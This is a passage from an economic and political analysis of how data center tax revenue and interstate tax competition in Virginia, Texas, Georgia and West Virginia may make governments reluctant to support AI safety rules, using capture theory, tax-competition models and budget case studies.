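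Loudoun's supervisors have credited data centers with school funding and low taxes, which also points to dependence. A supervisor could make these claims without ever receiving a donation, because the county's budget supports the claims. But Juli Briskman, who praised the school funding, also asked for the pause on new applications. An official who recognizes the dependence may try to reduce it instead of protecting the industry.

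A speaker quoted in Legally Sociable's *An American county on track to have 60% of revenue* compares Loudoun to governments that rely on oil and gas revenue, and argues that such a government eventually can't regulate the industry as its people want. This is a claim about dependence because it doesn't require the industry to bribe or persuade anyone. The speaker adds, however, that Loudoun's own staff had warned the county against relying on so much data center money.

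### Campaign money and private interests

Fort Worth, Texas, is a more likely example of regulatory capture. Salon reports that the mayor and eight council members accepted $46,000 in campaign contributions from the chief executive of Black Mountain Energy, which was developing a data center in the city. That averages about $5,100 per official. All nine later helped the project move forward.

The contributions are a reason for suspicion, but they fall short of what Carpenter and Moss require. The executive may have given money to politicians who already supported development, and the council may have wanted the tax revenue anyway. Better evidence would be how the same officials treated similar projects whose developers gave them nothing, or how members who received no money voted. After protests, the council passed a 90-day moratorium on data centers that didn't apply to the Black Mountain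 project, so if the contributions did buy support, they bought it for that project and not for the whole industry.

An official's private financial stake raises a different problem, a conflict of interest. Suppose a county commissioner owns shares in a company that sells internet connections to data centers, and votes on a tax break for one of its customers. The commissioner could profit even if the tax break left the county worse off. Stopping all lobbying and gifts wouldn't remove this motive, and neither would replacing the county's revenue from data centers. The county could address the conflict by having the commissioner sell the shares or stay out of the vote.

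### Gifts to towns

Developers also give money to communities instead of politicians. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes several such gifts. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in the city of Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion data center in Saline Township. Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Some residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, called it a bribe when NorthPoint Development offered every household $10,000 if the company could build a data center for Amazon there.

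If a town approved a data center only because of a gift like this, the policy would change when the gifts stopped. That makes the gift a form of industry influence, but not necessarily capture. The money offered in Hazle Township would go to people who live near the data center, and they might reasonably decide that $10,000 is fair compensation for the noise and traffic. To show capture, a critic would have to explain why the approval was bad for the public even after counting the payments.

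These gifts are also small compared with tax revenue in the counties that depend on it most. The $10 million for Saline is about what Prince William County expects in tax revenue from data centers every week. A one-time gift may help a developer get its first approval, but it can't explain much about a county that already collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from data centers.

Sometimes the government asks for gifts before developers offer them. According to Hoplamazian, the energy office of Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told counties to make "wish lists" for data center developers. A county that follows this advice is negotiating what it will get in return for its consent. It may also come to rely on the gifts as another source of revenue that it would not want to lose.

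### Nondisclosure agreements

Officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement promise not to reveal a developer's identity or plans during negotiations. The agreement makes opposition harder, because residents can't object to a project they haven't heard of. In Stigler's terms, it raises the cost of information for everyone outside the deal, but it doesn't give officials a reason to approve the project. The developer may insist on secrecy, or a county that badly wants the investment may readily agree to it so that other places don't make a competing offer.

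Officials can keep a project quiet in other ways. Salon reports that the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce and the mayor's office used a loophole to avoid the city council's usual rezoning and hearing process for an xAI data center. Nearby residents learned about the project when the chamber announced the deal.

Several politicians, including Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, have promoted bans on nondisclosure agreements with data center developers. Salon dismisses the bans because they leave a struggling town with the same reasons to accept a bad deal. It attributes those reasons partly to the loss of federal money, which it says fell from 15–25 percent of city governments' revenue in the late 1970s to 3 percent by the 2000s.

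A ban on secrecy could change some decisions even in a town that needs the money. Fort Worth adopted its moratorium after public anger, which residents could hardly have expressed about projects they didn't know existed. Openness doesn't guarantee that opponents will win, however. Marietta's council approved its data center 5 to 2 while a crowd chanted against it.

### Could dependence just be good representation?

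Many of the voters who elect a county board want low taxes and good schools. If tax revenue from data centers makes both possible, a board that protects the industry may be doing what its voters want. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that some people would measure the public interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose. By that standard, a county's dependence is a legitimate choice, and people elsewhere have no obvious right to call it a failure.

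Residents may not really have made this choice, since many don't know how much of their tax bill data centers replace. Lindblom also thought that business helps form voters' preferences, so an industry may have partly created its own popular support. That claim is difficult to test, and critics could use it to dismiss almost any opinion they disliked. Loudoun's residents have also disagreed with the industry, and their complaints led to the pause.

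The stronger reply is that residents can weigh a data center's noise against its tax revenue because they experience both, but they can't make the same decision for people elsewhere, who would share the danger from an unsafe AI model and get none of the revenue. Carpenter and Moss cite James Madison, who defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, whose common interest conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the whole community. A majority in one county could fit that definition.

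A rough calculation shows how a county's interests can diverge from the country's. Loudoun has about 0.13 percent of the American population. Suppose an AI safety rule prevented an average of $1 billion of damage a year, spread evenly across the population, but reduced Loudoun's data center revenue by 1 percent. The county's residents would gain about $1.3 million a year, while their government would lose about $12.8 million of the roughly $1.28 billion it expected in fiscal 2026. The board would be serving its residents well by opposing the rule, even though the damage prevented nationally would be almost 80 times the county's loss.

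The board would still be entitled to tell the state legislature about that loss. Legislators need to know who would pay for a rule, and they can compensate a county if the rule is worth having. The danger is that they will hear mainly from the county, because it has a large and definite amount at stake while each person who would benefit from the rule has only a little. Stigler made this argument about industries, but it applies just as well to local governments.

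Leaving the decision to the state would only partly solve the problem. Virginia has less than 3 percent of the U.S. population, so most of the benefit of a safety rule would go to people who can't vote for the state's legislators either.

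## Why taxing mobile investment can weaken a government's rules

A county that would lose revenue under a safety rule has a reason to oppose it, and the strength of that reason depends on how much investment would go elsewhere. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, a 1988 paper by the economists Oates and Schwab, models local governments that compete for investment with a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. In the model, competition alone need not weaken the rules. A community of identical workers chooses the right limit if it leaves capital untaxed, but it chooses one that is too lax if it taxes capital, because each investment it attracts then also brings in revenue.

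Pollution can stand for any harm that a rule prevents, and capital for anything a company invests, including servers.

### The model

Many small communities share a fixed national stock of capital, which moves freely between them, while workers do not move. No community is large enough to change the return investors earn nationally.

- k is the capital per worker in one community.
- e is the pollution per worker that the community allows, so a higher e means a laxer rule.
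- f(k, e) is output per worker, which rises with both.
- fₖ and fₑ are the extra output from one more unit of capital and from one more unit of allowed pollution.
- r is the return that investors can earn elsewhere.
- t is the community's yearly tax on each unit of capital.
- y is a resident's income from other sources, and c is what the resident can spend.
- H is the payment that would just compensate a resident for one more unit of pollution.

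Investors bring in capital until its extra output covers only the return they could earn elsewhere plus the tax, so fₖ = r + t. Workers receive the rest of the output as wages, f − k·fₖ. The community also shares out the tax revenue, t·k, among them. A resident can therefore spend:

c = y + (f − k·fₖ) + t·k = y + f − r·k

The tax drops out because residents get it back. One more unit of capital adds fₖ to output and costs r, so the net gain is fₖ − r, which equals the tax rate t. As long as t is positive, residents would gain by cutting it a little and letting more capital in. If t were negative, the community would be subsidizing capital that costs more than it produces, so the best tax rate is zero.

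Now suppose the community allows one more unit of pollution. Output rises directly by fₑ. Capital also becomes more productive there, so some moves in; call that amount a. (Formally, a = −fₖₑ/fₖₖ, the boost that a laxer rule gives to capital's productivity, divided by how fast that productivity falls as more capital arrives.) Each unit that moves in is worth t to residents, who keep loosening the rule until the gain equals the harm:

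H = fₑ + t·a

With no tax, this becomes H = fₑ. The harm that the last unit of pollution does to the people who breathe it equals the value of the extra production it allows, which is efficient. With a positive tax, H is larger than fₑ, so the community accepts pollution that does more harm than the extra production is worth.

For example, suppose one more unit of pollution adds $60 to output and attracts $500 of capital, which the community taxes at 4 percent. The tax brings in $20, so residents will accept up to $80 of harm from that unit. But the country doesn't gain the $20, because the capital came from another community, which loses the same revenue. If every community loosens its rule in the same way, they all become more polluted without attracting extra capital.

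Not every tax has this effect. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) presents a later version of the model in which communities provide services to companies, such as roads and police. An efficient community taxes capital just enough to charge companies for those services and for the pollution it allows. The distortion comes from revenue beyond that amount. Data centers need few services, so the county keeps most of what they pay. They occupy about 4 percent of Loudoun's commercial parcels but supply around 40 percent of its general fund, according to a working paper by Hill (2026), *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements*.

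Fiscal dependence makes the distortion worse. Zhao Peihan (2012), in a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, extended the model to governments that pay for public services only by taxing capital. The extended model multiplies the revenue term, t·a, by the amount residents would pay for another dollar of public spending. If they would pay $1.50, the $20 counts as $30, and the community accepts up to $90 of harm. A county that could easily raise the money some other way would have a multiplier close to one.

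Economists still dispute the 1988 finding that communities choose efficient rules when they don't tax capital. Kunce and Shogren (2005), in *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation*, argue that communities are unlikely to choose efficient rules in practice. The dispute matters less for data centers because the counties in question tax capital heavily.

### When the harm falls elsewhere

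In the 1988 model, pollution harms only the community that allows it. Noise from a data center is roughly like this. Oates contrasts such local harms with carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and concludes that a central government should set the standard for it. Serious harm from an AI model is closer to the carbon dioxide case. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm to patients would be the same whichever county's servers had trained it.

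If a community bears only a share s of the harm, it loosens its rule until s·H = fₑ + t·a. The small share and the tax revenue both loosen the rule, and each strengthens the other's effect.

Suppose a county could attract $1 billion of servers by getting a safety rule loosened. Under Loudoun's tax rate and its pre-2026 assessment schedule, the county would collect $20.75 million from them in the first year. The looser rule would cause $200 million of expected harm, meaning the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The county would bear 1 percent of this, or $2 million, and come out $18.75 million ahead. The country would lose the whole $200 million, assuming the servers' owner would otherwise have paid similar taxes elsewhere in the country.

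The county would reject this deal if it bore more than about 10.4 percent of the harm, or if it got no tax or other benefit from the servers, since even a $2 million share of the harm would then be too much. At a 1 percent share, each dollar of tax can outweigh up to $100 of harm to the country in the county's decision. One percent is a high estimate, because if the harm were spread evenly across the American population, Loudoun's part would be about $260,000.

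The calculation is different for a state government. Virginia, with a little under 3 percent of the U.S. population, would bear up to $6 million of the same harm. Its electricity tax on data centers would raise $6 million a year only if the new servers drew about 62 megawatts continuously, roughly three times what a typical new data center drew in 2023. The state can write AI safety rules, but it might well lose more than it gained by loosening one, unless its legislators also counted the county's revenue.

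Studies of pollution show that governments regulate harm less strictly when it leaves their territory. Shelby Gerking reviews several in a chapter of Ingram and Hong (2008), *Fiscal Decentralization and Land Policies*. In one, Hilary Sigman studied states that had taken over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act. These states let water quality fall by about 4 percent where part of the discharge flowed into another state, which cost the states downstream about $17 million. Another study found that industrial plants release more toxic chemicals in counties on a state border than in interior counties. The effect on rivers is modest, and much river pollution stays near its source.

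Gerking also describes Arik Levinson's model of states that tax toxic waste, some of which companies ship elsewhere. If a 1 percent rise in the cost of disposal cuts local disposal by 1 percent, the state sets that cost at the full social harm multiplied by the share of waste that stays. Companies pay for 80 percent of the harm when 80 percent of the waste stays, and would pay for 1 percent if only 1 percent stayed.

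Local rules can also be too strict. Yamagishi shows that this happens under some conditions when governments don't coordinate, even though pollution crosses their borders. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes neighbors who block a facility whose total benefits exceed its total costs, which he regards as the same failure in reverse. A county could easily place excessive limits on data center buildings and still oppose a worthwhile AI safety rule, because its residents hear the fans but share almost none of the danger from the models.

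Swire also questions what the 1988 model assumes about officials. He mainly objects that they don't automatically do what their residents want, but also that they lack the knowledge the model assumes they have. They would need to know how much investment a looser rule will attract, how that will affect wages, how much harm will follow, and how much their residents will mind. For AI, the revenue is far easier to estimate than the harm. A county budget office can work out the first year's tax on $1 billion of servers in a minute. The $200 million of harm in the example is invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real figure with similar confidence. Officials who rely on the numbers they can defend will probably give the revenue too much weight.

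### Do companies respond?

The tax revenue a government gains by loosening a rule is the tax rate multiplied by the additional investment the looser rule attracts. If companies would invest the same amount either way, even a county that collects a lot of tax from them has no revenue reason to weaken the rule.

The evidence for factories is mixed. Federal clean air rules are stricter in areas with dirty air, and Gerking cites studies that found companies moving or shifting production to areas with looser rules. Earlier research had found little sign of this. Gerking's own study followed chlorinated solvent waste from 1988 to 2004 and found that state taxes on disposal made no difference to how much waste companies produced or disposed of. New cleaning methods had sharply reduced the waste by 2004 and may have hidden a response to the taxes, but the study found none in the first years either.

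Governments may act as if investment were mobile even when it isn't. Oates reviewed the research in 2001 and thought it gave little overall support to the idea of a race to the bottom, in which governments keep undercutting each other's standards. Konisky and Woods have since examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found that states follow their competitors toward weaker enforcement more readily than toward stricter enforcement, as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. This finding is better evidence about what officials fear than about what companies would do.

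The size of the government also matters. The 1988 model assumes that each community is a tiny part of the capital market. A large one affects the return investors can get elsewhere, so less of its investment would earn more by leaving. *Environmental Standards in a Large Open Economy* finds that such a government can still choose efficient standards if it taxes capital at the right rate, which is no longer zero. In Zhao's version, the distortion disappears when there is only one jurisdiction. Hill puts Virginia's share of the world's hyperscale market at roughly 35 percent, which is far from tiny. Its legislature could probably tighten a rule with less fear of losing investment than one of its counties could.

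### The obsolescing bargain

A government gains bargaining power over a company once the company has built something it can't move. Raymond Vernon described this shift in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, and scholars call it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first deal between a multinational company and a host country favors the company, which can still go elsewhere. After the company invests, it can't easily withdraw its assets, so the host can demand more. A mining company might win a low tax rate before it digs and face a much higher one after it has spent a billion dollars on the mine.

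The theory works best for mines and oil wells. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms companies got, but in manufacturing it did not automatically shift toward the host country. Any host that wants more investment also has to consider how its treatment of one company will look to the next.

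Prince William County's experience fits Vernon's argument but doesn't prove it. The county more than tripled its tax rate on computer equipment after the data center industry had settled there, and the industry stayed and the tax base kept growing. But demand for computing was rising fast, and the tax base might have grown faster at the old rate.

Only part of the investment in a data center is fixed in place. The building, substation and power lines stay, and about half of Prince William County's data center revenue comes from buildings and land. The other half comes from computers, which operators replace every few years, and the county can't make them install the new ones there.

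Under Loudoun's current assessment schedule, an operator with $1 billion of servers that replaces a fifth of them each year, retiring each server after five years, would pay about $13.3 million a year in equipment tax. If it started sending the replacements to a site in another state, its tax bill would fall by 38 percent in the first year and by a total of 66 percent by the second, without it retiring any working machine early. The operator can therefore, in effect, renegotiate each time it orders servers. A mine owner who stopped investing would still own the ore in the ground, which the host government could tax for as long as the mine ran.

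### When a threat to leave is credible

A company's threat to take its investment elsewhere is credible only if the company would be better off following through. That depends on which investment it is threatening to withhold.

Leaving a finished building is expensive. The building and supporting systems of a typical 2023 data center cost $100 million to $200 million. If it held $500 million of servers, Loudoun's equipment tax on them would come to about $33 million over five years. No sensible owner would abandon the building to avoid that tax, even if another county charged nothing. A company that rents space can leave more easily. Hill distinguishes hyperscale operators, which build campuses for their own use, from colocation providers, which lease space and power to many customers. When a lease ends, the customer can install its next servers elsewhere, while the landlord still has the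 building.

Redirecting new servers costs much less, provided the company has space and electricity elsewhere. Big cloud companies often do, because they build ahead of demand. But when AI developers are short of computing power, an operator that left a powered room in Loudoun empty would lose business. The threat to redirect servers is therefore weakest during a boom and becomes more serious in a slump, when rooms stand empty in several states and the county can least afford to lose the tax revenue.

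A company has the most freedom when choosing its next site, but its options are still limited. Hill ranks cheap, reliable electricity as the top consideration, followed by land, fiber-optic connections, water and tax treatment. Some customers also need their data processed nearby, although a company can train an AI model far from any user. These needs explain how a county like Loudoun could collect so much tax for so long. The equipment tax adds about 6.6 percent to the price of a server over five years, which a company may gladly pay for a good power supply and thousands of existing connections. If power runs short, the county becomes less attractive even if its rules stay the same. In the year when grid problems slowed equipment upgrades, Loudoun lost revenue that lighter regulation could not have preserved.

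Permits also make it harder for companies to leave. A developer with an approved site and a promised power connection would have to start again elsewhere, and a year's delay could cost more than complying with many rules. Tesla stayed in Brandenburg even though its factory opened eight months late. Before approval, the prospect of delay weakens the county's position, because a company that expects a long fight has good reason to try a place that will decide faster.

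The Data Center Coalition warned Loudoun's supervisors that an abrupt pause would upset investment plans. That was believable for new sites, but it would have been much less believable as a threat about existing buildings. Threatening to move servers gives a company no leverage against a rule on AI models, because the rule applies to the developer wherever its servers are. A company could still say that such a rule would make it buy less computing altogether, but that is a prediction about its business, and officials should ask for evidence.

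### Which governments are most exposed

By this reasoning, a government is under more pressure when more of its data center revenue depends on decisions that companies have yet to make. The size of that revenue is therefore a poor guide to the pressure.

Governments still recruiting data centers are the most exposed to a developer's threat to build elsewhere. Stafford County expects data centers to supply 45 percent of its revenue growth over five years, but it has few completed facilities that would be hard to move. A developer there can leave before construction starts, and officials who have planned school budgets around the expected revenue would feel the loss even though they never received the money.

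Loudoun and Prince William are exposed in another way. Although they can tax what is already there, as Prince William has shown, they need companies to keep filling the data centers with new machines. A rule that raised costs for one year might do the counties little harm, but they would lose tax revenue almost at once if a rule persuaded operators to put the next generation of AI chips in another state.

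A town that taxes only land and buildings, or that has a contract for fixed yearly payments, has much less reason to fear losing that money once construction ends. It may depend on the money just as heavily, but the company can't easily stop paying, so the town has less reason to fight a safety rule on the company's behalf.

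## How states compete with tax breaks and lighter rules

States compete for data centers mainly by waiving sales tax on the equipment inside them. By July 2026, at least 38 states offered tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). Some states also promise lighter rules, which could matter more for AI safety.

### Why states match each other's tax breaks

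Many of these states would probably collect more money if none of them waived the tax. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had.

Suppose two states share 20 data centers. Each center brings its state $5 million a year in sales tax, if the state charges it, and $10 million in other revenue. If both states have the same policy, each gets ten centers. If only one waives the tax, six centers move there from the other state.

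| | State B charges the tax | State B waives the tax |
|---|---|---|
| State A charges the tax | A gets $150 million, B gets $150 million | A gets $60 million, B gets $160 million |
| State A waives the tax | A gets $160 million, B gets $60 million | A gets $100 million, B gets $100 million |

A does better by waiving the tax whether B charges it ($160 million instead of $150 million) or waives it ($100 million instead of $60 million). The same is true for B, so both waive the tax, and each ends up $50 million a year worse off than if both had charged it.

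The dilemma disappears if fewer data centers would move. If only three of the ten moved, a state that waived the tax alone would get $130 million, less than the $150 million it would get by keeping the tax. A state that kept the tax while its neighbor waived it would get $105 million, more than the $100 million it would get by waiving it too. Both states would therefore keep the tax.

North Carolina and Virginia behaved much like the two states in the table when both wanted an Apple data center in 2009. After Apple indicated that it was leaning toward Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditor. Apple chose North Carolina. The next year, Virginia broadened its own exemption, partly to compete with North Carolina,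 according to *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programs for Virginia's legislature.

States have also competed by asking for less in return. Between 2012 and 2016 a third of states lowered the requirements for their data center incentives. In 2022 Georgia cut its requirements for data centers in the state's smallest counties from 20 new jobs to five, and from $100 million of investment to $25 million.

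### What the exemptions cost

Official estimates of what the tax breaks cost are hard to compare because some include only the state's lost revenue, while others also include the sales tax that local governments would have collected.

| State | Period | Estimated loss | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State and local |
| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | About $1.6 billion | State only |
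| Georgia | Fiscal 2025 | $474 million | State only |
| Georgia | 2027, projected | $762 million | State only |
| Texas | 2028–29, two years, projected | $3.3 billion | State only |

Virginia's larger figure comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which relies on what operators report. Virginia Business takes the state's share from Virginia's annual financial report. State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). That is less than in fiscal 2025, even though the industry is still growing fast, so the forecast may well be too low.

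The cost of the exemption in Texas has risen more than 200-fold, from $14.6 million in the two-year budget of 2014–15, according to the Texas Senate, to a projected $3.3 billion. That projection leaves out local property tax breaks and is already out of date, as Red River Radio (2026) reported from a hearing in July. At the hearing, the state's chief revenue estimator told senators that Texas had approved 59 more data centers for the exemption in 2026 and expected to approve about ten more each month, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

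Texas also knows little about what it gets for the money. Its comptroller had audited 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach of their terms, at least four of them because they hadn't created the required jobs. At least 14 states don't even disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to a report by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026).

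Local governments in Texas are gaining much more from data centers than the state is, because the state bears most of the cost of the sales tax exemption while counties, cities and school districts collect property tax on the data centers it attracts. *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) reports a study projecting that data centers will pay local governments $5.1 billion a year by 2028.

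### How much investment depends on the tax break

An exemption is worth its cost only if it attracts enough investment that would not have come otherwise. Economists call this portion of the subsidized investment the but-for share.

In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, the economist Timothy Bartik reviews 34 estimates from 30 studies of business incentives in general. He concludes that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that get it, and he thinks many of the studies overestimate that share.

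Virginia's official estimate for data centers is far higher, at up to 90 percent, but JLARC inferred that figure rather than measuring it. It calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale, also developed by Bartik, that converts the size of an incentive into the share of activity it is likely to cause. The scale does not account for Virginia's fiber-optic cables, skilled workers or closeness to federal customers, and JLARC warned that it could not verify what motivates executives. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a tax break that large may have more influence than the typical incentives in Bartik's review.

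Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, borrowed Virginia's estimate that 90 percent of data center construction was due to the tax break. By 2025, Justice and Shepherd had state records on 34 data centers and a database of data centers in all 50 states. They used these to build a statistical model that accounted for competing tax breaks in nearby states, and the estimate fell to 30 percent, meaning that the other 70 percent of construction would have happened anyway. A single model can't settle the question, but this estimate is at least based on where companies actually built.

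Virginia's tax department still used 90 percent in January 2026. The choice matters a great deal, as the department's own figures show. It estimates that the investments of fiscal 2025 will bring the state $994 million over five years and local governments $2.08 billion. The exemption on those investments cost the state about $1.6 billion and local governments about $340 million. If Virginia repealed the exemption, the data centers that still came would pay both the ordinary taxes and the sales tax:

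| | State collects | Local governments collect |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption stays | $994 million | $2.08 billion |
| Repeal, 30% of investment lost | $1.82 billion | $1.69 billion |
| Repeal, 90% of investment lost | $259 million | $242 million |

With Georgia's but-for share of 30 percent, the state would gain about $820 million from repeal and local governments would lose about $380 million. The state gains from repeal if the but-for share is below about 62 percent, but local governments gain only if it is below about 14 percent. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the lost investment would have paid the same taxes as the rest. But it explains why Loudoun County's economic development director lobbied for an exemption that costs the state so much.

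These estimates also weaken the claim that stricter rules would end investment. The exemption saves operators nearly 6 percent of the price of their equipment each time they replace it. If removing it would stop only 30 percent of construction, a safety rule that cost them less should stop less. The effect should be smaller still for a rule on AI models, which a developer can't escape by choosing another state. But losing 30 percent of construction would be serious for a county like Loudoun, so officials there have reason to worry about a tax change even if the industry exaggerates its threats.

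Data centers in the three counties around Seattle and Tacoma saved about $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 under a Washington State tax exemption for urban areas. They used it only to refurbish existing buildings, so it attracted no new construction, and the state's legislative auditor recommended letting it expire. The result may not apply everywhere, because land and power probably matter more in such a crowded area than in a rural county.

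### Second thoughts in Georgia and Texas

*Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026) reports that legislators in at least 28 of the 38 states with incentives considered ending or shrinking them in 2026. This changes the game in the table, because a company has less reason to leave a state that restores its sales tax if neighboring states are doing the same.

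Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, writing that it would undermine investments that operators and their customers had already made. In 2026 Matt Brass, a Republican senator who had voted to create the exemption in 2018, led a new attempt to end it for future projects. He told Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026) that opposition to a proposed $17 billion campus near his home had "probably flipped me 100%". The developer said it had chosen the site mainly because it was close to existing power lines, which supports Brass's view that data centers would still come without the exemption.

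Brass's bill passed the Senate in March. Supporters of the exemption replied that the state had promised it until the early 2030s and that construction workers would lose jobs if it ended sooner. The legislators who wanted to end it disagreed about how to spend the new revenue. Brass and his allies proposed cutting income taxes, while members of the House preferred to pay for a cap on property taxes.

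Either plan would make Georgia depend more on data centers. A state that waives the sales tax gives up revenue but has little to lose if data centers leave. If a state instead charges the tax and uses the revenue for permanent tax cuts, it faces a budget shortfall whenever companies buy fewer servers. Ending a subsidy can therefore give a state government the same worry that Loudoun's supervisors have, and the state government can vote on AI laws.

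Texas state senator Joan Huffman filed a bill on November 10, 2026, to repeal the state's tax exemption for data centers, according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Huffman chairs the Senate Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013. In July, the Data Center Coalition had warned her committee that a full repeal could end Texas's rise as the top market for data center construction. The legislature will take up the question in 2027.

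### Virginia's budget fight

In February 2026 the Virginia Senate's budget committee proposed ending the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. The House of Delegates wanted to extend the exemption and add restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) told its clients that the provisions in each plan would "materially impair or effectively eliminate" the exemption.

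Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, but they couldn't agree on the exemption for four months. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate committee, held town halls around the state to argue that data centers should "pay their fair share". Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House didn't want to end the exemption before studying the effect on business. The House speaker, Don Scott, called the dispute "a civil war among Democrats". If the dispute had lasted past June 30, it would have caused the first state government shutdown in Virginia's history.

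The main argument for keeping the exemption was that Virginia had promised it. The legislature had extended it to 2035, and companies had signed agreements with the state to invest and create jobs. Opponents of repeal worried that ending the exemption before 2035 would damage Virginia's reputation for stable policy, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*.

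According to JLARC's 2019 description of the agreements, however, companies could use the exemption through 2035 unless the legislature changed the expiration date. A company that read its agreement carefully would have known that the exemption might end early. It could still reasonably have expected the state not to do this without good cause, and companies considering Virginia later would notice if the state did.

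The industry warned that repealing the tax exemption could halt investment in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. This threat to leave had worked before. But by 2026 other states were considering restrictions too, and Senate Democrats bet that this gave them leverage to demand more money, as E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported.

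On June 16 the Senate committee gave up on repeal and instead proposed a fee, which Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes as a tiered charge on data centers' diesel generators. It would have raised $1.7 billion over two years. The two sides then settled on a smaller tax on electricity, an idea Spanberger said she had first proposed that spring. On June 22 the budget passed the Senate 23 to 16 and the House 71 to 22. Spanberger signed it on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

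The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Data center operators pay $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour they use, whether they buy the electricity or generate it themselves.
- The tax applies from July 1, 2026, until July 1, 2028.
- No more than $600 million a year goes into the state's general fund.
- The state refunds anything above that amount to operators, in proportion to what each of them paid, after taking out its administrative costs.

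The deal left almost everyone dissatisfied. The Data Center Coalition predicted that the tax would drive away investment and jobs. An environmental group, the Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund, complained that the state was still giving the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in subsidies. Senator Danica Roem said she would propose repealing the exemption again the next year, even though she represents part of Prince William County, one of the counties that depend most on data centers.

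### Did Virginia show strength or become dependent?

Virginia's tax shows that a state can take more money from the industry even when companies threaten to leave. The state will recover about 46 percent of what it expects to lose through the exemption in fiscal 2027. The legislature chose a tax that applies to every working data center, including those that an operator can't afford to abandon. But it also gave up on repealing the exemption and on the larger fee, so the threat to leave, or concern about the state's reputation, probably had some effect. It is too early to know whether the tax has reduced investment.

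Virginia also needs the money now. The same budget gave state employees a 3.5 percent raise and increased spending on schools. The tax will expire in 2028 but the raises will continue, so legislators will have to renew the tax, replace it or cut spending. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that a state trying to discourage electricity use would not refund the excess, and concludes that Virginia set the tax to raise enough revenue to balance its budget.

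This dependence is still mild. The $1.2 billion that Virginia expects over two years is about 0.6 percent of its $207 billion budget, most of which the legislature can't spend freely. It is 1.6 percent of the Senate committee's $76 billion spending plan, which is also far below the share in Loudoun.

The cap also limits how much the state could lose if data centers slow down. Tax revenue reaches the $600 million annual cap when Virginia's data centers draw about 6,200 megawatts on average. If they drew 7,000 megawatts, the state would collect about $675 million and refund $75 million of it. The data centers could then cut their power use by 10 percent without costing the general fund anything. Above the cap, new data centers add nothing to what the state keeps from this tax, so it has less reason to fear a safety rule that slows growth.

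Full repeal of the exemption would make the state more dependent on data centers. The state would collect more than a billion dollars a year in revenue that rises and falls with companies' server purchases. Critics of the subsidy may have good reasons to want that money, but it would give legislators more to lose from any AI law that reduces those purchases.

### West Virginia makes the revenue everyone's business

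West Virginia has deliberately given the whole state an interest in data center revenue. Its House Bill 2014 of 2025 exempts "high impact data centers", and small electric grids built to power them, from county and city rules on zoning, noise, lighting and land use. A county that objects to a large project therefore can't use the powers that Loudoun used in November 2026.

The law also takes most of the property tax away from the place that hosts the data center. If a certified data center paid $100 million, the money would go to:

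- a fund for reducing the state's personal income tax: $50 million
- the host county: $30 million
- the other 54 counties, according to population: $10 million
- a fund for economic development grants: $5 million
- a fund for the electric grid: $5 million

Under this formula, the people who live with data center noise get less than a third of the revenue, while taxpayers across the state share half. This probably strengthens both local opposition and statewide support. Once the state has cut its income tax rates, losing a large data center could mean raising them again, which few legislators would want to explain to voters.

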